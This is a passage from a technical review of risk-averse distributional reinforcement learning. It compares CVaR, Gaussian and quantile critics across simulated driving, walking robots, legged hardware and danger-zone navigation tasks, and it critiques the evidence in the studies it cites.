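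In the merge, by contrast, the car succeeded in only 1 to 7 per cent of trials at α = 0.02, depending on the condition, while DDPG succeeded in 95 to 99 per cent. At α = 0.02 the car collided in 0 to 1 per cent of trials, so in at least 92 per cent it neither crashed nor merged.

Tang and colleagues' summary that success stayed high therefore holds for the left turn but not for the most cautious merge. That caution was also a poor trade. DDPG failed in at most 5 of 100 trials, so caution could have prevented at most about five crashes, while at least 88 fewer merges were completed. A car stuck at the end of a slip road also creates dangers that its own collision count won't capture.

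The car may have refused to merge because its objective favoured waiting, not because training failed. If even a well-executed merge ends in a crash 2 per cent of the time, CVaR at 0.02 averages only crashes, so waiting scores better as long as its penalty is smaller than a crash's. In that case, the problem is the choice of such an extreme level for a task with some unavoidable risk. This explanation assumes that the code used the correct multiple.

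DDPG's results also show that the changed traffic posed little danger to the merge. This risk-neutral policy still succeeded at least 95% of the time, so a more cautious one could prevent few failures. The test measures conservatism well but provides little evidence about robustness.

At α = 1, where the objective should be the ordinary mean, the car collided in 15 per cent of left turns under training conditions, while DDPG, which also maximises the mean, had no collisions. The gap is too wide to be chance in 100 trials, though a single poor training run could produce it. The misprinted formula would not explain it, because a literal reading makes α = 1 slightly cautious, which should reduce crashes. A more likely cause is that one network had to learn every risk level at once, or that the extra variance output made the critic's estimate of the mean less accurate.

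The apparent benefit of risk aversion in the left turn depends on the baseline. Within the same network, crashes drop from 15 per cent at α = 1 to none at low α, but risk aversion offered no reduction relative to DDPG in the conditions both trained on. Only the shifted conditions can show a benefit from risk aversion itself, and a version of the network trained solely at α = 1 would have been a cleaner baseline for them.

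### Raising the penalty instead

Tang and colleagues considered using a larger collision penalty instead of a risk measure to reduce crashes, but found that penalties such as −1,000 led to policies that kept the car stationary.

In simple cases the two approaches are the same. The brisk walk's CVaR is 12 − 3.2/β for any β of 0.1 or more. A risk-neutral robot that receives −F for a fall values the walk at 10.8 − 0.1F. The two values are equal when F = 32/β − 12, so using CVaR at 0.25 is equivalent to changing a fall's return from −20 to −116, and using CVaR at 0.1 is equivalent to changing it to −308. As long as the chance of a fall is below β, CVaR multiplies the shortfall by 1/β.

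CVaR and a heavy penalty have different effects once bad outcomes become common. CVaR can never be lower than the worst possible return, so on the wet floor it stops at −20. A penalty can lower the mean much further. If an untrained robot falls half the time and each fall returns −1,000, walking has a mean of −494. Early in training a driving agent crashes often, so a heavy penalty makes every movement look far worse than standing still. An agent that stands still then collects no evidence that skilled driving is safe. This probably explains the policies that didn't move, although Tang and colleagues' finding doesn't isolate the cause.

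A new penalty also changes the reward, so the user has to retrain the critic, whereas with Tang and colleagues' actor the user only has to change α.

The merge shows that training with a risk measure can also produce a car that hardly ever goes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports a similar result for a simulated robot that has to reach goals among many hazards. They allowed a total cost of 25 per episode and measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. As they weighted cost more heavily, the robot gave up its task and return approached zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. This happened with four kinds of method, including one with a quantile critic that penalised the CVaR of future costs at each state. These were single training runs, but none of the 17 settings they measured in full met the limit.

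Heavier weights did work on simulated running tasks with a speed limit. The two-legged HalfCheetah met the cost limit at several weights and kept a return near 2,900. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. This is possible when running below a speed limit but may not be on a route through dense hazards. DDPG's record suggests that safe and successful episodes were also plentiful in the merge task, which makes it harder to attribute the policy's not merging at α = 0.02 to the road.

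### Two peaks and one bell curve

Driving returns tend to have two peaks, one for trips that end well and one for crashes. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance has only one peak, which falls between the two or near the larger one. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) objected in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the Gaussian restriction "may undermine the advantages" of learning a distribution, and they represented returns by samples instead.

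The size of the error depends on how often crashes happen. Suppose a safe trip has a fixed return and a crash lowers it by 100. The table shows the CVaR at 0.1, expressed as a loss relative to a safe trip, for the true distribution and for a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

| Chance of a crash | True loss | Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 6 |
| 1% | 10 | 18 |
| 5% | 50 | 43 |
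| 10% | 100 | 63 |
| 50% | 100 | 138 |

The Gaussian overestimates the danger when the chance of a crash is below about 3.7 per cent. Above that, it underestimates the danger until crashes become so common that its average over the worst cases is worse than any crash. At smaller CVaR levels, the underestimation starts at a lower crash probability. With CVaR at 0.02 and a 2 per cent chance of a crash, the true average loss in the worst cases is the full 100, but the Gaussian estimate is 36.

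Exaggerating very rare crashes can keep a stationary agent from moving. When the chance of a crash p is small, the standard deviation grows with √p, while the true CVaR loss grows in proportion to p, so the Gaussian version penalizes the first small increase in risk most heavily. On the wet floor, the true CVaR at 0.9 rises steadily with speed, so a slightly risk-averse robot should walk briskly. The Gaussian value is also higher for the brisk walk (6.9) than for the shuffle (6), but it is only 5.8 at a speed of 0.05, so an actor that starts from the shuffle and follows the gradient will stay there. A car waiting to merge could get stuck in the same way, at almost any risk level, even if its critic had the mean and variance exactly right.

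Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) tested the two-peak problem directly in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*. They designed a toy game in which an agency sends spies on missions. Bolder missions yield more information on average but leave more traces, which count as the cost. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so total costs are close to normally distributed. In the other, spies who have gathered too little information after five missions retire early, so the cost distribution has two peaks.

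They trained WCSAC with a Gaussian critic and with an implicit quantile critic, then ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes. With one peak, both versions kept CVaR within the limit, though the Gaussian version gave up more than necessary at low α. With two peaks, the Gaussian version stayed within the limit only for α between 0.7 and 1. Below 0.7, it exceeded the limit by more as α fell, even though a lower α is meant to make the policy more cautious. The quantile version stayed within the limit at every level, but was also more pessimistic than necessary at low α.

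Unlike the driving tests, that experiment isolates the effect of the distribution's shape. A second comparison supports its result. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set a target of 0.2 or 0.1 for the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold. WCSAC missed the target with its Gaussian critic but met it with a Weibull distribution, whose tail can shrink faster or more slowly than a Gaussian's. A richer distribution therefore need not require a full quantile critic if a simple family fits the tail.

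Other results are less favourable to quantiles. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a Gaussian critic slightly beat an implicit quantile network in performance and safety on a navigation task. The settings had been tuned for the Gaussian, which may account for the difference. The Gaussian critic also predicted more uncertainty, and may have been safer because it overestimated it. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) found that WCSAC with a quantile critic failed to meet its risk-based cost limits on two navigation tasks, which they attributed to the difficulty of optimising a non-linear risk estimate.

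The most recent test of the Gaussian approach uses the correct formula. Tetteh and Fleming trained a Gaussian WCSAC at α = 0.1 on four running tasks with speed limits, with three training runs each, and compared it with their own agent, which uses quantile critics. The figures are averages. The cost is measured over the worst tenth of episodes and has a limit of 25.

| Task | Gaussian: return | Gaussian: worst-tenth cost | Quantile: return | Quantile: worst-tenth cost |
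|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 | 2,868 | 0 |
| Ant | −683 | 4.5 | 2,656 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 481 | 34.3 | 1,617 | 10.7 |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 179.8 | 877 | 1.0 |

Correcting the formula evidently does not make the method reliable. On the Ant, the Gaussian agent stayed within the limit but earned a negative return, so it was safe without doing the task. On the one-legged Hopper, it earned slightly more than the quantile agent but exceeded the limit by a factor of seven.

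However, the table can't show that the bell curve is to blame, because the two agents also differed in how heavily they weighted cost (5 for the Gaussian agent, 20 to 30 for the other) and in how they explored. Tetteh and Fleming also tested their own agent on the HalfCheetah and the Hopper with a penalty on the mean cost instead of its CVaR. It still met the limit in every run, and its average return on the Hopper was higher. At least on those two tasks, the agent did not need a model of the tail to control it.

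## Walking robots tested with motor noise and changed mass

Simulated walking robots usually have perfect motors and constant mass. Two studies, from 2020 and 2022, trained risk-averse agents under these conditions, then tested them with noisy motors or a heavier or lighter body. Risk aversion helped in both studies, but often under the unchanged physics too, so the gains are hard to interpret. Neither study included a policy trained against a disturbance adversary.

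### Fifty-one sampled returns

Singh and colleagues had objected to the Gaussian critic, so they built one that can represent a return distribution of any shape. Like Debes and Tuytelaars's critic, it turns random numbers into sampled returns, 51 for each state-action pair.

To train the critic, the program sorts these samples and treats the i-th lowest as an estimate of the quantile at (i − ½)/51. The rest of the training is the same as for a fixed-grid critic.

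For CVaR at level β, the actor follows the average gradient of the lowest 51β samples (rounded down), as it would with a fixed grid of quantiles.

Singh and colleagues define their risk level α as the fraction of outcomes excluded from the top of the distribution, so α = 0 is risk-neutral and β = 1 − α. Their best setting on HalfCheetah was α = 0.1, or CVaR at 0.9, which averages the lowest 45 of the 51 samples. Their best on Walker2d was α = 0.5, or CVaR at 0.5, which averages the lowest 25.

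Both settings are mildly risk-averse. At 0.9, the brisk walk on the wet floor is worth 8.4, against a mean of 8.8, so the robot would still choose it over the shuffle, which is certain to return 6. At 0.5, the brisk walk is worth 5.6, so the robot would narrowly prefer the shuffle.

### Noisy motors

The tests used three simulated robots: BipedalWalker, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Singh and colleagues added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the motor commands only during testing, at several levels including none. They trained five policies per setting and ran each for 1,000 episodes.

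On BipedalWalker, every risk-averse setting beat the risk-neutral one at every noise level. On HalfCheetah, CVaR at 0.9 did best throughout. On Walker2d, the risk-neutral policy was the most sensitive to noise, and CVaR at 0.5 did best with or without it. The results are shown in plots without a table, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The size of the noise is also uncertain. Singh and colleagues define its level as a variance of 0.3 times the largest allowed action, which is 1 for BipedalWalker, but the plots for that robot go up to 1.5.

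Risk aversion also helped without noise, so the plots are better evidence that the policies are good than that they are robust. A policy that scores 500 more than another at every noise level is better, but its score falls by just as much as motor noise increases. A more robust policy's score would fall less, and Singh and colleagues describe a smaller drop only for Walker2d.

The plotted return distributions are also hard to interpret because each pools 5,000 episodes from five policies. A single failed training run would supply a fifth of the data, so the low-return end of a curve may come from that run rather than from unlucky episodes.

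When the robot and its motors are unchanged, leaving out the critic's highest return samples may help mainly by correcting overestimates, since there is little real risk to avoid. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are deterministic once an episode has started, and so is the policy when it acts without exploration noise. The true return of an action is then a single number, so its CVaR equals its mean at every level. Any spread among the critic's 51 samples must come from the critic's own errors, including those that arise because the policy keeps changing.

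Singh and colleagues write that they chose these tasks because a fall brings a large penalty. In the standard versions, only BipedalWalker has such a penalty, subtracting 100 from the reward. A fall in Walker2d just ends the episode, and HalfCheetah continues even if the robot lands on its back.

### A penalty on the spread of returns

Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation*, changed the robot's mass instead. Their agent builds on truncated quantile critics (TQC), an extension of soft actor-critic in which several networks each predict 25 quantiles. The program pools the predictions for the next state, sorts them and discards the highest few before it computes the training targets. This counters overestimation. The actor then maximises the usual randomness bonus plus

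mean return − c × standard deviation of the return,

where c sets the caution and c = 0 gives ordinary TQC. Clavier and colleagues derive the penalty as an approximation to the worst mean return under physics close to the training physics.

This objective has the same form as CVaR under a Gaussian critic, and it too can fall below the worst possible return. With c = 5, the brisk walk scores 8.8 − 5 × 9.6 = −39.2, though the worst outcome is −20. Unlike true CVaR, the objective also penalizes variation caused by unusually high returns. Suppose an action returns 6 nine times in ten and 26 otherwise. It can never do worse than the shuffle, but with c = 1 it scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the agent would choose the shuffle.

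Clavier and colleagues trained their agent at a relative mass of 1 and tested it from 0.5 to 2, averaging 20 episodes at each point. They compared it with soft actor-critic and with the same distributional critic at c = 0. The second comparison is more useful because it separates the effect of the penalty from that of a better critic.

On Hopper, a penalty of about 5 made the agent clearly more robust, and on Walker2d the best value was about 2. On HalfCheetah, too strong a penalty lowered the average return. With a suitable penalty, the agent beat soft actor-critic under changed mass on all three robots. As in the noise tests, the penalty also raised average returns and steadied training on Hopper and Walker2d. Clavier and colleagues could not explain these improvements, but they also plotted each curve as a fraction of its own maximum, which removes the advantage of a policy that has higher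 returns across all conditions.

These penalties are much heavier than the settings in the noise tests. If returns were normally distributed, CVaR at 0.9 and 0.5 would amount to subtracting 0.2 and 0.8 standard deviations from the mean return. A penalty of 2 would correspond to CVaR at about 0.06, and a penalty of 5 to averaging only the worst millionth of returns. The actual penalties may be heavier still, because the printed formula for the standard deviation adds up 25 squared deviations without dividing by 25, which makes the result five times too large.

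The best penalty c also varied by task, and the study gives little help in choosing it. On Hopper, 5 was the largest value tried, so the optimum may be higher. Clavier and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty where the ratio of mean return to variance is low. They put this ratio at about 10 for Hopper, 50 for Walker2d and 100 for HalfCheetah. But the ratio depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward halves it without changing how actions rank by mean minus c standard deviations. Choosing c from tests on changed masses also relies on knowing something about the change in advance.

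### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Motor noise takes a new value at every step, so its effects partly cancel, while a change of mass affects the robot's motion in the same direction for the whole episode. Suppose each step's error changes the robot's speed and the policy doesn't correct it. After 100 steps, a constant error of 0.1 adds up to 10, but independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 add up to a typical error of only 1, because the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps.

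A real policy observes its speed and posture and can correct both kinds of error, but doubling the mass makes its corrections inaccurate too, because the same net force produces half the acceleration and the legs carry twice the weight.

The noise test was also closer to the training conditions than the mass test was. Singh and colleagues' agent explored by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to its own commands, so its training data already included something like unreliable motors. Clavier and colleagues' agent had never moved a heavier body. The mass test is therefore better evidence about changed dynamics, even though it varies only the mass.

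### Later tests on simulated bodies

In a follow-up, *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues dropped the standard-deviation penalty, partly because its weight is hard to choose. Their new critic learns a single value per action, using an expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to low next-state values. They trained it on fixed physics and tested it on a grid of changed physics, varying one to three parameters at once on each of five robots.

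For four robots with one changed parameter, the table gives the worst case, which is the lowest average return at any point on the grid. TD3 is a risk-neutral agent. M2TD3 trains on the varied physics and optimizes for the worst case.

| Robot | TD3 | Expectile agent | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 680 | 2,770 | 2,830 |
| Hopper | 400 | 440 | 620 |
| Ant | 2,220 | 2,650 | 3,840 |
| HalfCheetah | −340 | −270 | 3,140 |

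The expectile agent had a better worst case than TD3 in all 15 combinations of robot and number of changes, but a poorer one than M2TD3 in 12. Risk aversion alone gave nearly the full benefit of training on changed bodies on Walker2d, but almost none of it on HalfCheetah. When the expectile agent also trained on randomly varied physics, it beat M2TD3 in 9 of the 15 combinations, so the benefits of risk aversion and varied training can add to each other.

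More recent results also differ between robots. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) added penalties to the reward but did not change the physics. An objective that combined the mean with CVaR improved results on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but made little difference on Hopper, the robot that had needed the heaviest penalty in 2022. The appropriate level of risk aversion evidently depends on the reward and the disturbance as well as the robot's body.

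*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) again trained agents with fixed physics, then tested them with changed mass, friction and gravity. Its risk-sensitive agent had the highest average return under the unchanged physics in four of five tasks, so on these benchmarks caution still does not clearly lower average return.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) comes closer to separating robustness from better training, because it takes agents already trained on fixed physics and makes them pessimistic only when they act. At each step, a planner uses a learned model to predict the states that possible actions would lead to. It then shifts each predicted state a short distance in the direction that most lowers its estimated value, and chooses actions that still do well.

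The networks stay the same, so better training cannot explain a gain. On Hopper, this planning reduced the loss of return under changed torso mass and friction, while planning without the pessimistic shifts often gave no benefit. On Reacher, a simulated arm, planning without the shifts already helped considerably. Shifts of up to 0.075 worked well on Hopper under changed mass, but a shift of 0.12 made performance worse.

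### Risk-averse critics on legged robots

Most work on real legged robots uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the actor differently. The agent tries an action, and PPO makes it more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. To add caution, the designer replaces the critic's mean value with a risk measure. For a single step, the comparison is

A = r + γV_β(s′) − V_β(s),

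where V_β(s) is the risk measure of the return distribution in state s. The actor needs only the critic's values and not their slopes with respect to the action. It therefore avoids the misleading slopes that can make a CVaR actor speed up when it should slow down.

*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to ANYmal, a four-legged robot. It used a quantile critic and let the operator change the risk level while the robot walks. In simulation, the risk-neutral version matched ordinary PPO (27.6 against 27.9), while the DSAC of Ma and colleagues reached 21.1 and never learned to walk properly.

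They then commanded the real robot to climb two steps. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Setting | 27 cm: refused / failed / climbed | 41 cm: refused / failed / climbed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

The robot could not climb the high step at any setting, so refusing was the right choice there. On the low step, the risk-seeking robot climbed most often and had the fewest failed attempts, but eight tries per setting are too few to rank the settings.

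These policies used Wang's measure. A CVaR version performed worst of the variants in simulation, and Schneider and colleagues suspect that ignoring part of the distribution made training less stable. They trained each variant only once, but Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, had similar trouble with the same algorithm on a wheeled robot with an arm. Their Wang version learned to pick up a cube, but the CVaR version and ordinary PPO did not, so the task was hard even without CVaR.

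*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports success with CVaR at the mild level of 0.5. The researchers varied the robot's mass by −0.5 to +1 kg in training, then tested it in simulation with a 4.5 kg arm on its back. On flat ground, the robot stayed up for an average of 99 per cent of the episode with the CVaR policy, 19 per cent with PPO, and 23 per cent with PPO trained with wider random variation. On rough ground with pushes, the figures were 32, 13 and 15 per cent, respectively. They also ran the CVaR policy on a real Aliengo robot, but give no success rates for it.

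The gain on flat ground is very large for such mild caution. Shi and colleagues had added random penalties for dangerous postures and movements, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, to give the critic a tail of bad returns to learn from. But CVaR at 0.5 can at most double the weight of an outcome. A penalty of 100 at that probability averages 0.01, or 0.02 with its weight doubled. The payload test has no risk-neutral agent with the same critic and penalties, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from caution.

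Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, measured the cost of caution more directly. They used no distributional critic. Their agents maximise the mean return while keeping CVaR above a threshold that rises as the policy improves. In eight changed simulations, CVaR at 0.05 earned nearly twice PPO's return when motor commands arrived late or the speed sensor drifted. A level of 0.25 did best with changed friction, and PPO did best on a slope and with changed motor gains. On a real Unitree Go2 robot, with 15 trials per condition, the results were:

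| Test | CVaR at 0.05 | CVaR at 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, time taken | 18 s | 15 s | 12 s |
| Ramp, success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf with hidden obstacles, success | 85% | 60% | 55% |

All three policies succeeded in every trial on flat ground, where caution only slowed the robot down. The most cautious policy, 0.05, failed to climb the ramp in 30 per cent of trials but stayed upright best on the turf. Zeng and Dixit therefore let the robot try all three policies and keep the one that earned the most reward. Within about two minutes, it chose PPO on flat ground and the 0.25 policy on the ramp. It rejected the 0.05 policy on the turf, even though that policy fell least there, because the reward also depends on speed.

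Training a real robot with a distributional critic does not necessarily make it cautious. *HiLo* (2025) used one on a humanoid because training converged 2.5 times faster than with PPO. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) used one to choose training conditions. Its critic predicts the distribution of future safety costs, such as collisions of the lower leg, and the robot trains more often on the terrain and random events with the highest average cost in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. The actor's objective does not change, so this adds no incentive to avoid dangerous steps.

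When training ranked conditions by CVaR, real ANYmal robots hit a 25 cm step with the lower leg in 10.7 per cent of crossings, against 25.7 per cent with the standard training schedule and 29.0 per cent with one that favours terrain where the robot is improving. On a staircase, such collisions occurred in none of 50 trials, against 33 of 50 with the standard schedule, at almost the same walking speed. There is weaker evidence that using the tail of the cost distribution, rather than its mean, matters. In simulation, ranking conditions by CVaR gave 93.1 per cent success and ranking them by mean cost gave 90.4 per cent, but the difference varied widely between training runs. The robot also learned to avoid only the contacts that the cost counted. The cost left out foot scuffs, which were twice as common on the 25 cm step as with the schedule that favours improvement.

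## Distributional soft actor-critic in navigation with danger zones

A robot that can choose its route can be cautious by going around a danger, but most walking tasks don't allow this. Ma and colleagues tested the risk-averse version of their distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC) on an easy and a hard task of this kind, where the robot can choose its route. Training on CVaR at 0.1 reduced the worst losses on the easy task with almost no drawback. On the hard task, the same objective gave the worst results of the six tested, even when measured by CVaR at 0.1.

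### An entropy bonus inside the return

Soft actor-critic adds a bonus of −α log π(a|s) to the reward for each action. Here π(a|s) is the probability density that the policy assigns to the action, and α, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Unlikely actions earn more, so the average bonus rises with the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely its actions vary. DSAC puts the bonus into the distributional Bellman equation:

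Z(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ [Z(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]  (equality in distribution)

For a fixed policy, repeated updates converge just as they do without the entropy bonus. The bonus also steadies learning while the policy improves. In the earlier example, one action returned exactly 0 and the other was a gamble returning about ±1, so a tiny error in the means could switch the agent completely from one to the other. With the bonus, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). If the gamble looks better by 0.1 and α = 0.2, the agent picks it about 62 per cent of the time. If an error reverses the order, the gamble's share of the training target falls from 62 to 38 per cent, whereas without the bonus it would fall from 100 to 0. Ma and colleagues proved that, with the bonus, the estimates settle on a single return distribution as the policy improves, although an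 individual update can still move them further from it.

DSAC counters overestimation by training two critics and building its targets from the lower of their estimates at each quantile. Suppose one critic's ten quantiles for the brisk walk are one −20 and nine 12s, and the other's are one −15 and nine 11s. Their means are 8.8 and 8.4, and ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) would use the lower mean, 8.4. DSAC combines the −20 with the nine 11s, which gives a mean of 7.9. Ma and colleagues argue that these lower estimates make the critics more accurate. Their evidence is that the two critics' estimates are closer together in DSAC than in SAC, but both estimates could still be wrong.

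The risk-neutral version of DSAC did well on six standard simulated robots. On the Ant, its best score during training, averaged over six runs, was 7,729, against 5,791 for TD4, an agent with the same kind of critic but no entropy bonus. On the Humanoid, the scores were 8,673 and 7,256. TD4 was slightly ahead on the two-legged Walker2d. The bonus seems to matter most for robots with many joints, where there are more combinations of movements to try.

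### Distorting only the rewards

The risk-sensitive version, RDSAC, splits the return in two. Z_R is the discounted sum of rewards, and Z_H is the discounted sum of the −log π terms from the next step on. Two quantile networks learn these distributions and share every layer except the last. The actor then maximises

ρ[Z_R(s,a)] + α E[Z_H(s,a)] − α log π(a|s),

where ρ is the chosen risk measure. Only the rewards pass through ρ, while the entropy terms enter as ordinary averages.

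Without the split, variation in the bonus would count as risk. An episode could land in the worst tenth only because the policy happened to draw common actions, which earn small bonuses.

Even with this split, the risk measure can still discourage exploration, because random actions also affect the rewards. A robot that takes noisy steps along the edge of a danger zone will sometimes enter it, which lowers its CVaR. The robot can raise its CVaR by keeping its distance or by acting less randomly. The entropy bonus favors randomness, and the temperature determines which effect is stronger. Ma and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.2 for both navigation tasks. The Ant has eight joints with commands between −1 and 1, so the bonus averages at most about 1.1 per step, which is small compared with the penalties in the hard task.

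### Results in two danger zones

The two tasks are variants of tasks in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) that were designed for agents that learn from recorded data.

In Risky Mass Point, a point moves through a unit square to a goal in the corner at (0, 0). A circular danger zone of radius 0.3 lies in the middle. At distance d from the zone's centre, the point incurs a penalty of 10 with probability 0.1·exp(−4(d/0.3)²). This probability is one in ten at the centre and about one in 550 at the edge, so a path that crosses only the edge of the zone is nearly safe. The reward also favours reaching the goal quickly.

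Ma and colleagues trained five agents per objective for 200,000 steps and ran each for 100 episodes. In the tables, MSD is the mean minus the downside semideviation, and the last column is the average over each agent's worst episode.

| Training objective | Mean | CVaR at 0.25 | CVaR at 0.1 | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (risk-neutral) | −7.20 | −10.53 | −13.61 | −19.25 |
| CVaR at 0.25 | −7.13 | −9.59 | −11.04 | −16.34 |
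| CVaR at 0.1 | −7.35 | −9.76 | −10.80 | −14.17 |
| Wang, λ = 0.75 | −7.12 | −9.67 | −11.28 | −16.95 |
| CPW, η = 0.71 | −7.16 | −10.21 | −12.89 | −19.11 |
| MSD | −7.20 | −9.66 | −11.01 | −15.33 |

Each CVaR objective gave the best result on its own measure, as risk-averse training should. Training on CVaR at 0.1 raised the average of the worst tenth of episodes from −13.6 to −10.8 and lowered the mean by 0.15, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The mean fell so little because the detour is short. From (0.8, 0.8), the straight line to the goal runs through the centre of the zone, and the shortest way around is only about 16 per cent longer.

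Risky Ant replaces the point with a four-legged robot on a 10 × 10 field. The danger zone has a radius of 3, and the penalty is 200. The agent has to learn how to walk as well as where to go, and it trained for 3 million steps.

| Training objective | Mean | CVaR at 0.25 | CVaR at 0.1 | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (risk-neutral) | −442 | −671 | −813 | −1,409 |
| CVaR at 0.25 | −427 | −646 | −776 | −1,123 |
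| CVaR at 0.1 | −920 | −1,371 | −1,623 | −2,088 |
| Wang, λ = 0.75 | −384 | −554 | −651 | −947 |
| CPW, η = 0.71 | −423 | −644 | −779 | −1,245 |
| MSD | −397 | −591 | −718 | −1,276 |

The agent trained on CVaR at 0.1 did twice as badly in its worst tenth of episodes as the risk-neutral agent, so it did not trade average return for safety. The risk-neutral policy would have scored better even on the objective this agent was trained to optimize. The five runs also differed widely. The standard deviation of their mean returns was 375, compared with 9 for CVaR at 0.25. Two runs near −460 and three near −1,230 would produce almost exactly the reported mean and spread, so some of the agents may have learned the task.

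The agent using Wang's measure did best in every column, including the mean, where it beat the risk-neutral agent by 58, well beyond the variation between runs. As with the Atari scores, this lead in the mean suggests imperfect learning, so the table reflects how well each agent learned as much as how cautious it was.

### Why CVaR at 0.1 failed on the ant

Ma and colleagues blame poor exploration, saying that CVaR at 0.1 ignores most good outcomes. That can't be the whole explanation, because CVaR at 0.25 also ignores the best three quarters of outcomes and did at least as well as the risk-neutral objective.

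The CVaR level may matter because it determines how good a policy must be before further improvement raises the objective. Suppose an untrained ant's return is −300 if it reaches the goal and −1,000 if it doesn't, and a change in its policy raises its chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent. The mean rises by 140 and the Wang value by about 56, but CVaR stays at −1,000 at both 0.25 and 0.1. CVaR at 0.25 starts to rise only once the ant succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time, and CVaR at 0.1 only above 90 per cent. Real returns change more gradually, because an ant that fails but gets closer to the goal loses less, so even CVaR at 0.1 can rise before the ant succeeds that often.

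Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem "blindness to success". They studied agents that run a batch of N episodes and learn only from the worst fraction β. If a larger fraction b of episodes all share the same lowest return, the gradient is zero unless a batch happens to contain unusually few of them. The chance of this happening at least once in n updates is at most

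n·exp(−2N(b − β)²).

With β = 0.05, b = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the probability is below one in ten million over a million updates. Longer training would not help such an agent.

Their maze experiment shows that an agent can find a good strategy during exploration without learning from it. A short path to the goal passes a guard post, where a guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and takes away 32 points on average. A longer path is safe. During training, a standard CVaR agent took the safe path in up to half its episodes, but it never learned from them because its objective used only the worst 5 per cent of episodes, which never included any on the safe path.

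Greenberg and colleagues report similar limits for distributional agents. However, their theorem doesn't apply directly to Risky Ant because it requires many episodes with identical returns, which a distance-based reward rarely produces.

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani ran a better test of the exploration account on their original version of Risky Ant, keeping the objective but changing which agent collected the data. A risk-neutral DSAC agent collected the data, and a second agent trained only on those recordings to maximise CVaR at 0.1. The second agent learned to reach the goal while mostly avoiding the zone, with a mean of −456 and a CVaR at 0.1 of −687. When the same method was trained on the mean instead, it had a mean of −433 and a CVaR at 0.1 of −847. So CVaR at 0.1 can train a competent ant when a less cautious agent has explored, which supports the explanation of Ma and colleagues. The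 test doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the penalties were different and the method also lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions, which steers the agent towards what the recordings contain.

Too little training could also explain part of the result. The risk-neutral agent that made those recordings had trained for 5,000 episodes, or at most a million steps, and its mean return was still −866. Penalties account for no more than a quarter of that loss, so most of it came from reaching the goal slowly or not at all. The agent trained on CVaR at 0.1 performed similarly after 3 million steps. It may have been learning the same skills several times more slowly, in which case longer training would have fixed the problem. Ma and colleagues published no learning curves for the navigation tasks, so readers can't tell whether its return was still rising.

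Reward clipping raises a different doubt. According to their appendix, training rewards were clipped to between −10 and 10 in all experiments. This hardly matters for Risky Mass Point, where the penalty is 10, but on Risky Ant it would remove most of the penalty. If the ordinary reward is minus the distance to a goal in the corner, as in the 2021 task, an ant at the centre of the zone receives about −7 per step. A penalty of 200 would lower this to −207, but clipping would raise it to −10, leaving an effective penalty of about 3.

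The returns in the table are certainly unclipped, because they include values below −2,000, the lowest possible total over 200 steps if rewards were clipped at −10. It is unclear whether the code clipped rewards during training on this task. If it did, the comparison mainly shows which objective teaches an ant to walk to a goal, and provides little evidence about avoiding danger.

### Choosing a distortion

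Ma et al. recommend Wang's measure and MSD, which both give good outcomes some weight, based on results in Risky Ant. Schneider et al. and Groom et al. also had more success with Wang's measure than with CVaR on real and simulated robots.

On Risky Mass Point, where every agent learned the task, CVaR at 0.1 protected the worst tenth of episodes better than Wang's measure did, and its worst episodes were less bad (−14.2 against −17.0). Together, the two tables suggest a narrower rule: the objective should match what the user cares about if learning is easy, but a softer measure is worth using, despite its weaker protection, when a harsher one might prevent the agent from learning at all.

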